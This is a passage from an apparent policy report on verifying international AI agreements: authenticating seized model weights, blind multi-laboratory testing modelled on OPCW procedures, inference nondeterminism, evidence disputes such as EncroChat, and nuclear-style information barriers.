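| Training records | Checkpoints, optimizer states, settings and training data, preferably with a deposit made before training | The capturing state did the training itself |
| Shared-origin test | A related model that it has published or lets examiners see | Anybody could have trained the published model further |

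A developer hiding a forbidden model would probably deposit no hashes and offer no public service, and it could refuse to hand over its training records. It might still sign checkpoints automatically or later release a related model, but the capturing state could not count on either. Two states negotiating an agreement would therefore do well to make hash deposits compulsory from the start, before either has a model to hide.

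## Repeating the tests in independent laboratories

If a laboratory reports that a seized model can do something the agreement forbids, the accused state may say that the laboratory made a mistake or favoured the capturing state. Other laboratories can check this by repeating the test. If they get the same result, the first laboratory's finding is unlikely to be due to error or bias.

Repeating the tests in other laboratories can reveal errors in the analysis, but it can't show where the files came from, because a forged model would get the same score in every laboratory. Agreement between laboratories is about as likely if the capturing state altered the weights as if it did not, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the state altered them (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

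### How chemical laboratories qualify

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has long sent samples to outside laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse each of these samples. The inspectorate must also report the laboratories' equipment and methods in detail. In the procedure the OPCW describes, inspectors prepare eight portions, then give one to the inspected state, use two on site and set aside five for outside laboratories.

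The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the requirements for designation. A laboratory must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests, in which the organisers add chemicals to samples for laboratories to identify. A laboratory scores an A if it identifies every added chemical and a B if it misses one, and its last three scores must be three As, or two As and a B. It can therefore miss only one chemical in three tests, as Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024) points out in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were temporarily suspended.

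The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) gives laboratories 15 days to analyse the samples and report. They must identify each chemical by at least two different techniques and attach all the supporting data. A laboratory fails the whole test if it reports a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there. This is a sensible rule for evidence that may support an accusation against a government.

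In the latest round, most laboratories that lost marks had found the chemicals but had not documented them well enough. According to OPCW (2026), 12 of the 25 regular participants received an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. Seven of the eight laboratories with a B had reported all seven chemicals but supplied too little data for one of them. A Hungarian military laboratory also reported all seven, but its data were so weak that it got no credit for any.

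Laboratories that analyse real evidence receive three unmarked containers, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* explains. One holds the authentic sample, another a blank of similar material without any relevant chemical, and the third a control to which the OPCW has added a known chemical. If the staff report a relevant chemical in the blank, they have contaminated a sample or misread a result. If they miss the chemical in the control, they could have missed one in the authentic sample too.

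The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a trial of this system with laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States. All three identified the same chemical in the control and the authentic sample, and reported nothing in the blank. One also found a second chemical in the authentic sample after concentrating it heavily. That result does not contradict the others, because a more sensitive method can detect what another misses.

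When two laboratories receive portions of the same sample, the OPCW also keeps each from learning who the other is, according to its *Summary of the First Meeting* (2018). The laboratories may not subcontract the work, and they do not try to identify who carried out an attack.

### Adapting the system to models

Most of these rules have a fairly direct equivalent for models.

| For a chemical sample | For a seized model |
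|---|---|
| Inspectors divide the sample into portions | The custodian makes copies and checks that their hashes match |
| The blank contains no relevant chemical | One decoy is a similar model without the forbidden ability |
| The control contains a known chemical | Another decoy is a similar model that is known to have the ability |
| Two techniques have to agree | An automated test and a test by human specialists have to agree |
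| A false positive fails the laboratory | A laboratory that finds the ability in the blank decoy fails |
| Laboratories take a proficiency test every year | Laboratories regularly test models whose abilities the organisers already know |

The main advantage of model weights over soil samples, whose portions can differ, is that every laboratory can test an identical copy. If laboratories get different results from copies with the same hash, the cause must be their software, their hardware or their choice of test.

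The choice of test can easily make the largest difference. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 30% of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task would report a success rate of about 30%. A laboratory that allows ten attempts and counts any success would report

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

for the same model and tasks. Both would be right, but a reader who saw only the headline figures would think that they had tested different models.

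A laboratory with its own copy of the weights also avoids some of the problems that Dehghantanha and Homayoun list in reproducing an AI system's behaviour, such as a provider silently sending a request to another model. The laboratory can also turn off the model's random choice of words, though this does not quite guarantee the same answer every time.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

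At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. At temperature zero, a setting that turns off the random choice, it always picks the most probable one. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a Qwen model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers when it was sent the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. The first 102 tokens were always the same. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

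The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 disappears because it is too small to register beside 10²⁰. The company's researchers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

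A chip running a model splits long sums among its cores. The split can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the chip processes together. A busy server uses larger batches, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a calculation. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

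Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. It found that the unpredictable order in which cores finish their work, which many engineers had blamed for differences between runs, does not cause those differences when a model answers questions. This helps laboratories because they can control what else their machines are doing, but another type of chip or version of the software may still give a different result.

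Small differences can grow faster in a mixture-of-experts model, such as the Qwen model in this experiment. For each token, a router scores many blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last of these spots, a rounding difference can change which one is used, so different weights process the token. Some software also limits how many tokens each expert processes from a batch, so other requests in the batch can affect which experts a token reaches.

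These effects don't always change a test score. Queens is part of New York City, so a marker would accept either answer. The score is more likely to change in long tasks, such as breaking into a network, where one different command early on can determine whether the attempt succeeds.

### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab removed the differences between answers by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but generating them was slower. With a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds on the ordinary software, 55 seconds on the first modified version and 42 seconds (62% longer than normal) on an improved one.

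Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that the exact mode slowed the two fastest versions of its software by about 34% on average. Including a slower third version, individual workloads took 24% to 55% longer. In sets of 50 trials, the ordinary software gave up to 18 different outputs, while the exact mode gave only one in each set.

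A laboratory could easily accept such a slowdown, though a company with millions of users would notice it. With a 34% slowdown, a test that normally takes ten hours would take about thirteen and a half.

Model size was a more serious limit. In September 2025, LMSYS's exact mode did not yet work with mixture-of-experts models, or when the software split each layer across more than two chips. Thinking Machines Lab had already produced exactly repeatable results with one mixture-of-experts model, but laboratories might have to adapt the software themselves for an unusual seized model.

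LMSYS also made training repeatable, and two training runs of a model with 8 billion weights produced identical curves. This could help examiners who check a developer's records by repeating parts of the training. If they used the same hardware and software, they could require an exact match instead of allowing small differences that a forger might exploit.

Laboratories with different chips can compare probabilities instead of generated text. Each laboratory gives the model the same fixed passage and records the probability the model assigns to every next token. Because the passage is fixed, a small difference at one token cannot change the text that follows. Matching a seized copy to a developer's live service uses much the same calculation.

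### A protocol for blind testing

A neutral organiser could run the tests as follows.

1. The organiser and, if they are willing, the two states write down what the laboratories will test. They specify the tools, time limits, number of attempts, scoring rules and pass mark, and deposit a hash of the document before anyone tests the seized model.
2. Specialists write new questions after the seized copy's hash has received a timestamp, so that nobody can have trained the model on them.
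3. A programmer packs the test software and the libraries it needs into a container, a package that runs in much the same way on different machines. Each laboratory checks the container's hash. The container does not include the chips or their drivers, so the laboratories record those separately.
4. Every laboratory runs the container on a public model. The organiser uses the results to set tolerances, because they show how much the laboratories differ when nothing is in dispute.
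5. The organiser prepares the two decoys, labels the three models at random and deposits a hash of the list that matches labels to models. The list needs a secret random number too, because anyone could otherwise hash all six possible orders and see which matched.
6. At each laboratory, one person checks the models' hashes and loads them. The examiners who score the answers see only the labels, since the hash of the seized model may be public and would identify it.
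7. The laboratories submit their reports by the same deadline, without knowing who else is taking part.
8. The organiser reveals the labels and publishes the raw answers, scores, settings and logs, including those from failed runs.

Good decoys may be hard to make, because examiners could recognise a well-known public model by its style or by the name it gives itself. For the blank, the organiser could retrain a copy of the seized model until it fails at the forbidden task. The copy would keep most of the original's style. For the control, the organiser could use a public model that already has the ability, to avoid creating another dangerous model.

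A shared container makes the results comparable, but it also gives every laboratory the same bugs. If the scoring program marks wrong answers as correct, all three laboratories will report the same inflated score. Each laboratory should also run a test that its own staff designed, much as chemists have to confirm a result with a second technique.

Publishing the raw results would let critics find such mistakes. Anna Davey, a forensic consultant, told the OPCW's advisers in 2018 that lawyers rarely dispute established science in court and usually attack how a laboratory did its work. The science of testing models is new, so a laboratory should expect attacks on both the science and its own work. If the model's answers contain dangerous instructions, the organiser could publish only a hash of them and let specialists from both states read them under supervision.

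### A worked example

Suppose the organiser has 1,200 new questions about a forbidden skill and divides them at random into three sets of 400. Each laboratory gives its own set to all three models, which it knows only as A, B and C. The organiser later reveals that A was the seized model, B the control and C the blank. The invented results below show the number of correct answers out of 400.

| Model | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Laboratory 3 | Average |
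|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seized) | 251 | 236 | 260 | 249 (62%) |
| B (control) | 288 | 301 | 293 | 294 (74%) |
| C (blank) | 35 | 29 | 41 | 35 (9%) |

For the seized model, the laboratories' scores range from 59% to 65%. The accused state might call this a contradiction. But each laboratory used different questions, so some variation is inevitable even if all three did everything correctly. A chi-squared test compares the actual variation with the amount to expect from chance:

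X = Σ (xᵢ − m)² ÷ [m × (1 − m/n)]

Here xᵢ is a laboratory's number of correct answers, m is the average for the three laboratories and n is 400. For the seized model,

X = (2² + 13² + 11²) ÷ (249 × 0.3775) ≈ 3.13

With three laboratories, the probability of at least this much variation by chance is about

p = e^(−X/2) ≈ 0.21

If the laboratories differed only by chance, variation this large would occur about one time in five. The p-value is about 0.58 for the control and 0.32 for the blank. None of these results suggests a real disagreement.

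The gap between the seized model and the blank is 53.5 percentage points, about 33 times the standard error of 1.6 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. The laboratories agree that the seized model has the skill, though they differ slightly on how good it is.

Suppose Laboratory 2 had counted only 212 correct answers for the seized model. X would rise to 13.6 and p would fall to about 0.001, so the organiser should look for a cause, using the decoys to help narrow it down. If Laboratory 2 had also scored the control unusually low, its equipment or question set would be the likely problem. If only the seized model's score was low, the organiser should first check that the laboratory had loaded the right files with the right settings.

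Results can agree within sampling error even when the laboratories really differ. With 400 questions each, a comparison of two laboratories would detect a real difference of 5 percentage points only about 31% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, each would need about 1,500 questions. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if many are near-copies of one another.

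### Who should run the tests

Governments that dispute each other's evidence can still take part in the same laboratory system. The OPCW's designated laboratories include two each in Russia, China and the United States, and one in Iran. In the latest proficiency test, all seven received an A except one American laboratory, which did not take part. Russia has still rejected the OPCW's findings on Syria, but many of its objections concerned custody and responsibility, which a proficiency test does not cover.

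The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* says that it does not publicly disclose which laboratories contribute to a particular investigation. Russia has complained about this kind of secrecy. To keep the laboratories from conferring during tests of a model, the organiser could withhold their names until all the reports were in and then publish them.

No comparable system for AI includes the main rivals. The closest is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in 2024 under another name. According to the UK AI Security Institute (2026), the network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia are not members, so either could dismiss the network as a group of its rivals and their friends.

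The network has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, held in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could affect the results. The second, held in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

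The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute did not list the United States among the participants.

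Werner (2026) reported in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* that two of the network's members, the South Korean and Singaporean institutes, had since jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office tasks. They found that leaks remained a risk even without an attack. In July the network published a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), which treats finding faults in the test itself as a separate stage of an evaluation.

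These exercises give the institutes useful practice, but they are weak evidence of how closely laboratories would agree about a disputed model. Their main purpose was to improve testing methods, and the participants were partners with no reason to want different answers. The network does not appear to grade its members as the OPCW grades chemical laboratories. Regular proficiency tests on models with known abilities would provide such grades, and China and Russia could take part without joining the network.

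For an actual dispute, a reasonable panel would have three laboratories, one chosen by the accused state, one by the capturing state, and one that both accept. Some governments may object to sending evidence abroad. The US Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty on the condition that no sample taken on American soil could leave the country for analysis. A state could make a similar demand about its developer's weights, and the other laboratories' staff might then have to travel to the model.

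The accused state's own laboratory is worth including despite its interest in the result, as Syria's results after Khan Shaykhun showed. Decoys might not work on it, because its examiners could recognise their own country's model. They might also want to report a low score. The fixed container would stop them from choosing settings that weakened the model, and the other laboratories could calculate how probable the reported answers were under the same weights. Invented answers would usually be much less probable than ones the model had produced.

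## Keeping the source and the weights secret

A state that sends a seized model to several laboratories will face questions about how it got the files and will lose some control over who has the weights. Hiding the method makes the evidence easier to deny, and sharing the weights could spread a dangerous model. Both problems have come up before. European courts have argued for years over evidence from a secret police hack, and nuclear weapons specialists have looked for ways to test an object without revealing its design.

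### The secret hack of EncroChat

EncroChat sold modified phones with end-to-end encrypted messaging. According to CJEU (2024), the EU Court of Justice's judgment on the case, French police copied data from the company's server in 2018 and 2019 with a judge's permission. A joint team that included Dutch experts then wrote a Trojan, which is malware disguised as harmless software. In spring 2020 the police put it on the server and sent it to the phones as a fake update. It reportedly affected 32,477 of the 66,134 registered users, across 122 countries.

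France classified the method as a defence secret. Prosecutors in other countries received messages but no full account of how the French had collected and processed them, and defendants said that this made the data impossible to check. The software that parsed the raw data into readable conversations could have dropped or changed messages. Yehudi Moszkowicz, a defence lawyer in such cases, argues in Computer Weekly's *The European offensive against encrypted phone evidence* that the defence needs the raw files, with their hashes and signatures, to test for this. Prosecutors also had to link usernames to people, because users had not registered under their own names.

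In England, the argument was mostly about whether the Trojan had taken the messages from storage or intercepted them in transmission. English law generally admits stored messages at trial but excludes intercepted ones, and in *A v R* the Court of Appeal accepted that the EncroChat messages had come from storage. Computer Weekly reported that defence experts later reverse-engineered EncroChat phones to find out how the hack worked, but the trial judge still admitted the messages. In February 2024, the Dutch Supreme Court held that mutual trust between EU states obliged it to accept that French police had acted lawfully, and it did not examine the method (Computer Weekly, *Dutch Supreme Court approves use of EncroChat evidence*).

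### What the EU court decided in April 2024

A Berlin court questioned this trust. It pointed out that French secrecy prevented any technical expert from verifying the data, and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether German prosecutors could lawfully obtain the data.

On 30 April 2024, in case C-670/22, the court held that prosecutors could request the data even if nobody could yet verify their integrity, provided that the later trial was fair. However, a trial court must exclude evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. Most EncroChat convictions rested on the messages, so the second condition was usually easy to meet.

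The European Court of Justice's EncroChat judgment did not define what commenting effectively on evidence means. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case* noted that it also left open which data the defence should receive. Defendants who see only the finished messages can say that a conversation makes no sense, but they cannot tell whether the software left out the next conversation. A Lithuanian analysis, *Europos Sąjungos Teisingumo Teismo 2024 m. balandžio 30 d. sprendimas EncroChat byloje*, argues that nobody can comment effectively without knowing the method's essential technical features. The Berlin court later ruled the messages inadmissible in a drug case, according to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*.

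### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

National courts still disagree. Moszkowicz reported that in January 2026 a court in Imperia, Italy, excluded all the EncroChat data before it because France had kept the parsing secret, so nobody could check that the data were complete and uncontaminated. A month later, the English Court of Appeal rejected an appeal by a defendant whose trial had gone ahead without his expert evidence (36 Group's *James Bide-Thomas and Sebastian Walker successfully resist Encrochat appeal* (2026), from the prosecuting barristers' chambers).

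Similar disputes concern Sky ECC, another phone network that French police penetrated. A Zürich court excluded its messages in August 2025 because the police had taken keys from phones on Swiss territory without Switzerland's consent. In October 2026, a court in Catanzaro, Italy, excluded Sky ECC messages because the defendants could not challenge the French operation in either country, according to Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026). The same month, Austria's Constitutional Court ruled that courts may use foreign chat logs only if doing so respects Austrian fundamental rights, a lawyer in the case said in APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026).

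The EU's Court of Justice is considering whether France must let defendants abroad challenge the Sky ECC operation in French courts. Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court in the case, thinks France must. Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026) reported on 5 December that Biondi did not call the hack unlawful or favour excluding the evidence automatically. The court has not ruled yet, and even if it agrees with Biondi, defence lawyers may still not get the technical details.

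### What governments can take from these cases

The test of effective comment is a sensible standard for governments too. If a seized file is likely to decide whether a government believes an accusation, the accused state should be able to examine the file. The Imperia ruling also suggests which secrets to keep. A capturing state may need to hide the software flaw that let its agents in, but it has much less reason to hide the program that reassembled the files. It could release the copied data, the hashes and that program, and withhold only the method of entry. Withholding so little would be harder after an interception, because the raw packets may show where the recording device was.

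Letting the accused developer see the files can expose the source. If the developer only ever held that exact checkpoint on two servers, it knows where to look for the intruder.

A capturing state might instead pass the files through an ally. American authorities did something like this with ANOM, a phone network that the FBI secretly ran. Fair Trials' *Gert Raal Margus Reudolph v. Estonia Joint Written Intervention FT ECBA* (2026), a submission to the European Court of Human Rights, complains that the American documents did not name Lithuania, which had collected the messages, and that nobody supplied the Lithuanian court orders. With a seized model, each unnamed intermediary would add a period of custody that outsiders could not check.

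These legal remedies do not apply between rival states, which do not presume, as EU members do, that the others obey the law. A criminal court can throw out a case if prosecutors withhold too much, but no court can compel a capturing state to describe its operation, or an accused state to open its servers, unless that state has agreed to the court's authority. The main penalty for secrecy is that other governments may not believe the accusation, and a state that is ready to act alone may accept that.

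### Testing the model without spreading it

Every laboratory that holds the weights is another place from which somebody could steal them. Suppose each of three laboratories had a 5% chance of losing the weights in any year, and these risks were independent. The chance of at least one theft in two years would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The 5% figure is invented, but the real risk could be high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an assessment that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years.

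The accused developer may object to sharing the files even while it denies having made them. Its government can reasonably say both that the developer did not make the model and that nobody should copy a dangerous model. The organiser could avoid the argument by protecting the weights as if they were the developer's, without deciding whether they are.

One way to keep the weights secret is to hold the model in a closed room and bring the examiners to it. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe the controls that hosts used when the two countries rehearsed a nuclear inspection. Inspectors gave up their phones and watches, passed through a metal detector and wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts read before releasing. The same rules would suit a model. If the room's only outgoing link carried one megabyte a day, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about 5,500 years. A hidden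 memory card would be a more serious risk. Examiners could also remember an unusual feature of the model's design, which might be worth a lot to a competitor.

Protected hardware could let laboratories test the model without seeing its weights. Its chips encrypt their memory and let outsiders verify which program is running.

1. The laboratories agree on a test program and publish its hash.
2. The custodian encrypts the weights and keeps the key.
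3. The chip loads the program, hashes it, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The custodian checks the signature and the hash, and sends the decryption key only if both are right.
5. The chip decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs the test. It then signs a certificate that contains the result and the hashes of the program and the weights.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes certificates of this kind for evaluation results and for a model's training history. It says developers have already released a limited open-source version. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer, which may be based in one of the rival states, and whoever has the machine can try to attack it physically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for this use.

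A custodian could also reveal only a few blocks of the file and use a Merkle tree to prove that they belong to it. A hundred blocks of 1 MiB would disclose about 0.005% of a 2-terabyte model, far too little to run. Examiners could compare the blocks with a related model that the developer had published, but they could not tell from them what the captured model can do. The accused state or a neutral party should pick the blocks at random after the capturing state has fixed the root hash. Otherwise, the capturing state could alter part of the file and reveal only genuine blocks from the rest.

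Finally, both states could let a neutral examiner see everything, including the details of the operation, and report only conclusions. This protects the secrets well if the examiner is discreet. But the accused state could not comment effectively on evidence it had not seen, which was the complaint about EncroChat. It would help to let each state send an expert, bound to secrecy, who could watch the examiner work and publish a dissent.

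### Equipment that two rivals can trust

Whoever runs the tests, both sides have to trust the equipment. Nuclear inspectors would face this problem if they had to confirm that a sealed container held a warhead. The host must be sure that the detector reveals nothing about the warhead's design, and the inspectors must be sure that its readings are accurate. The inspectors could hide a recorder in a detector they bring, and the host could rig one it supplies to pass every container.

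Secrets are easier to protect when an inspection only has to answer a narrow question. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron measurements to distinguish banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The paper argues that AI has no comparable measurement that every expert would accept.

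In 2007, Britain and Norway began jointly designing an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only whether the object passed. Theirs connected a radiation detector to a small computer. It showed a green light if enough of the declared material was present and a red light if not, and the computer then deleted the data. The device was built from standard commercial parts, and the host could swap out any module at the inspectors' request so that they could examine it. After use, the inspectors could also examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

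Britain and Norway tested two prototypes of the barrier in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The barrier gave a green light all four times, and both teams finished with high confidence despite what their governments called "obvious weaknesses".

Some of the problems were practical. Seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, so some of them could have taken measurements unsupervised. More seriously, the teams only pretended to check the inspection equipment for tampering. Nothing they did could confirm that the object was the declared type of weapon in the first place, which specialists call the initialisation problem.

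A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went worse. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the British hosts would not provide building plans or discuss how the container was made. The Norwegian inspectors had incomplete information, worried that the host could fool the detector, and did not produce a suitable inspection plan.

The barrier improved, and by 2014 the partners had tested it on real plutonium to see whether the ratio of two isotopes was above an agreed threshold. They wrote its software in two programming languages to learn which version was easier to check. In 2015 they still described it as a research tool.

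Later researchers have tried to simplify the electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that nobody can yet fully inspect the tiny circuits in modern digital chips. Its researchers instead built an analog barrier that could tell a depleted uranium fake from highly enriched uranium, though they used simple shapes rather than realistic warhead parts. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party.

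### An information barrier for a model

A barrier for a model could run an agreed test and show only a green or red light. Each test would reveal at most one bit. Even a list marking each of 1,200 answers as right or wrong would hold only 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. Critics would still need the model's full answers, but they could read them inside the closed room and take out only their notes.

The chips would be harder to check than the British and Norwegian electronics. One precaution is to buy more machines than the test needs and take some apart. If somebody had rigged four of 20 servers and examiners dismantled ten at random, the chance of missing all four would be

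C(16, 10) ÷ C(20, 10) = 8,008 ÷ 184,756 ≈ 4%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k servers from n. This assumes that the examiners would recognise a rigged server when they saw one, which they might not if the change was inside a chip.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence on trusted chips. It proposes a gateway device that would tap the network cables of an AI data centre and record the traffic in a way both sides could trust. The operator could later use the record to show that it had run no undeclared work. The design is schematic, and it applies to a developer's own data centre, not to a copy of the weights that a rival already holds.

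In a warhead inspection, the state that wants to protect the secret also holds the warhead, but a state that has seized a model already has the weights, so a barrier can keep them only from the laboratories and other governments. The initialisation problem also remains, although a hash, which has no equivalent for warheads, can at least tie the model in the machine to the file the capturing state timestamped earlier.

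### Using the secret copy only as a lead

A capturing state could avoid most of these difficulties by never presenting its copy and instead telling inspectors where to look, so that they could obtain the model openly. Police used EncroChat messages partly in this way. Countries that received the messages had to promise to use them only as intelligence at first, and to get permission before using them in investigations. Drugs found through a message are still evidence even if a court distrusts the message itself. Computer Weekly reported that police seized 165 firearms, 5,600 kilograms of Class A drugs and £75 million in cash during the British operation.

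For a model, the capturing state would first timestamp a hash of its secret copy. It would then give an inspectorate the location and the hash, so the inspectors could search for the file without receiving the weights. They would copy any match in front of staff from both states, and that copy would become the evidence. If the developer learned what the inspectors were looking for, it could change a single weight and the hash would no longer match, so the inspectors would also need a way to compare similar models.

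The most serious drawback is the warning given to the developer. With 24 hours' notice, a developer with a 10-gigabit link could move 108 terabytes, enough for seven full training checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, and could delete them even faster. Nuclear inspectors acting on a tip from Israel found uranium particles at a site in Iran five months after Israel had named it, but a data centre is less likely to retain comparable evidence. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors there would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones.

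Inspections are also slow to arrange. The British and Norwegian partners concluded that improvised visits were unlikely to be very useful, because a cautious host would restrict them heavily. Planning a useful visit could take a long time, and the host might need its own regulators' consent. Two states could agree in advance on a procedure with a few hours' notice and a duty to preserve storage and logs as soon as a request arrives. A gateway device could then show whether large amounts of data had left the building. The inspectorate could also ask to visit several sites at once, so the developer could not tell which one the lead concerned.

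If the inspectors found nothing, the capturing state could still present its own copy, timestamped before the request. But the request would already have alerted the developer to a possible leak, and the accused state would cite the failed inspection in its defence. The capturing state should therefore decide before making the request whether it would be willing to reveal the copy.

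## The evidence file a rival state would need

Suppose State A says that a company in State B has secretly trained a model with a trillion parameters, and B denies it. A has 400 files totaling 2 terabytes and wants to convince other governments that the files are the company's model.

The two states' agreement uses the limits that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Each state must report any training run of more than 10²² operations before it starts, and no run may exceed 10²⁴. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (C ≈ 6 × N × D), so a trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights on every token passes the reporting threshold after about 1.7 billion tokens and the cap after about 167 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so almost any useful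 model of this size would break the agreement. In this invented case, developers must also deposit a hash of every checkpoint with a neutral body.

### The eight documents

| Document | Objection it answers | Who signs it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture report | Nobody knows where the files came from | The officers who took them, by number, and any outside witness | A neutral examiner sees all of it; B sees everything except the method of entry |
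| Hash list with timestamps | Somebody changed the files later | The officer who ran the program, and at least two outside timestamp authorities | Everyone |
| Custody log | Somebody had secret access to the drive | Both parties to each transfer | B's experts and the laboratories, with officers' names sealed |
| Companion material, such as settings, code, training logs and earlier checkpoints | The laboratories ran the model wrongly, or the weights alone prove no breach | The officer who copied it and the technician who received it | B's experts and the laboratories, in a closed room |
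| Origin evidence, such as a match with a deposited hash | The files never belonged to the company | The body that held the earlier record | Everyone, if it is a hash; otherwise experts from both states |
| Tamper tests | Somebody edited or forged the model before the record began | The examiners who ran them | Experts from both states and from other governments |
| Laboratory reports | The laboratory was biased or made a mistake | The examiners at each laboratory | Everyone, without any dangerous answers |
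| List of known gaps | A is hiding the weaknesses in its case | The official responsible for the file, and the neutral examiner | Everyone |

A's own officers sign the capture report and most of the custody log, so these documents will persuade only governments that already trust A to some extent. The timestamps and origin evidence are more useful because outsiders sign them.

A should list the gaps specifically, for example that no neutral person saw the capture, that the agents left the optimizer state behind, and that the drive was out of the vault for 40 minutes on 3 March for a reason nobody recorded. If B discovers these problems first, other governments will wonder what else A left out.

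A good file also makes vague objections harder to defend. *Witnessd* (2026), a proposal for documenting how somebody wrote a text, calls an allegation specific only if it names a mechanism and a limited period, implies what abilities the culprit needed, and can be independently tested. "The files could be fake" is not specific by this standard. B would meet the standard by alleging that "A's agents replaced the files on server 12 between 02:00 and 02:30, using an administrator's password", and could support this with the server's logs. But A should not dismiss an objection as vague if it is vague only because A has withheld the details.

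### Reporting by likelihood ratio

Examiners should report how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the model is genuine, and leave the final judgment to governments. The guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI 2024, foreword dated 2015) calls for a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the findings are under competing explanations. Examiners should consider at least two, normally one from each side. A ratio of 200 means that the findings are 200 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. The first explanation is not necessarily 200 times as likely to be true, because that also depends on how plausible each one was to begin with.

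Examiners should estimate these probabilities before they see the results, so that the results don't influence them. They could deposit a hash of their estimates before anyone searches B's list of deposited hashes. They should also check how much the ratio changes when they vary the uncertain figures. If B offers no explanation, ENFSI lets examiners choose one that reasonably reflects B's position, provided they say that a new explanation from B could change the result.

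A ratio can be huge but useless if it compares the wrong pair of explanations. The guideline gives the example of DNA on a suspect's hands when nobody disputes whose DNA it is, only how it got there. A huge ratio for whose DNA it is would not help settle that dispute. A huge ratio showing that A's model came from one that B's company had openly published would be equally useless, because B would not dispute that.

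The guideline normally lets laboratories assume that others collected, packed and transported an item properly, unless they have good reason to think otherwise. An accusation between rival states is surely such a reason. A laboratory that receives the model from A should therefore ask about its custody and report how any doubts limit the conclusions.

### ISO 21043 in 2026

ISO 21043 is a newer international standard for forensic science as a whole. Its five parts follow the process from the scene to the courtroom, according to NIST's *ISO 21043 Standards*. ISO (2025) published Parts 4 and 5 in June 2025. Part 4 covers how to interpret findings, whether examiners rely on their own judgment or a statistical model. Part 5 covers reports, which ISO (2025) says should be accurate, clear, complete and impartial, among other things.

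Part 2, on recovering and managing items, is under revision. The German standards body DIN (2026) reports that public consultation on the draft closed on 18 November 2026. If A and B write the standard into an agreement, they should specify which edition.

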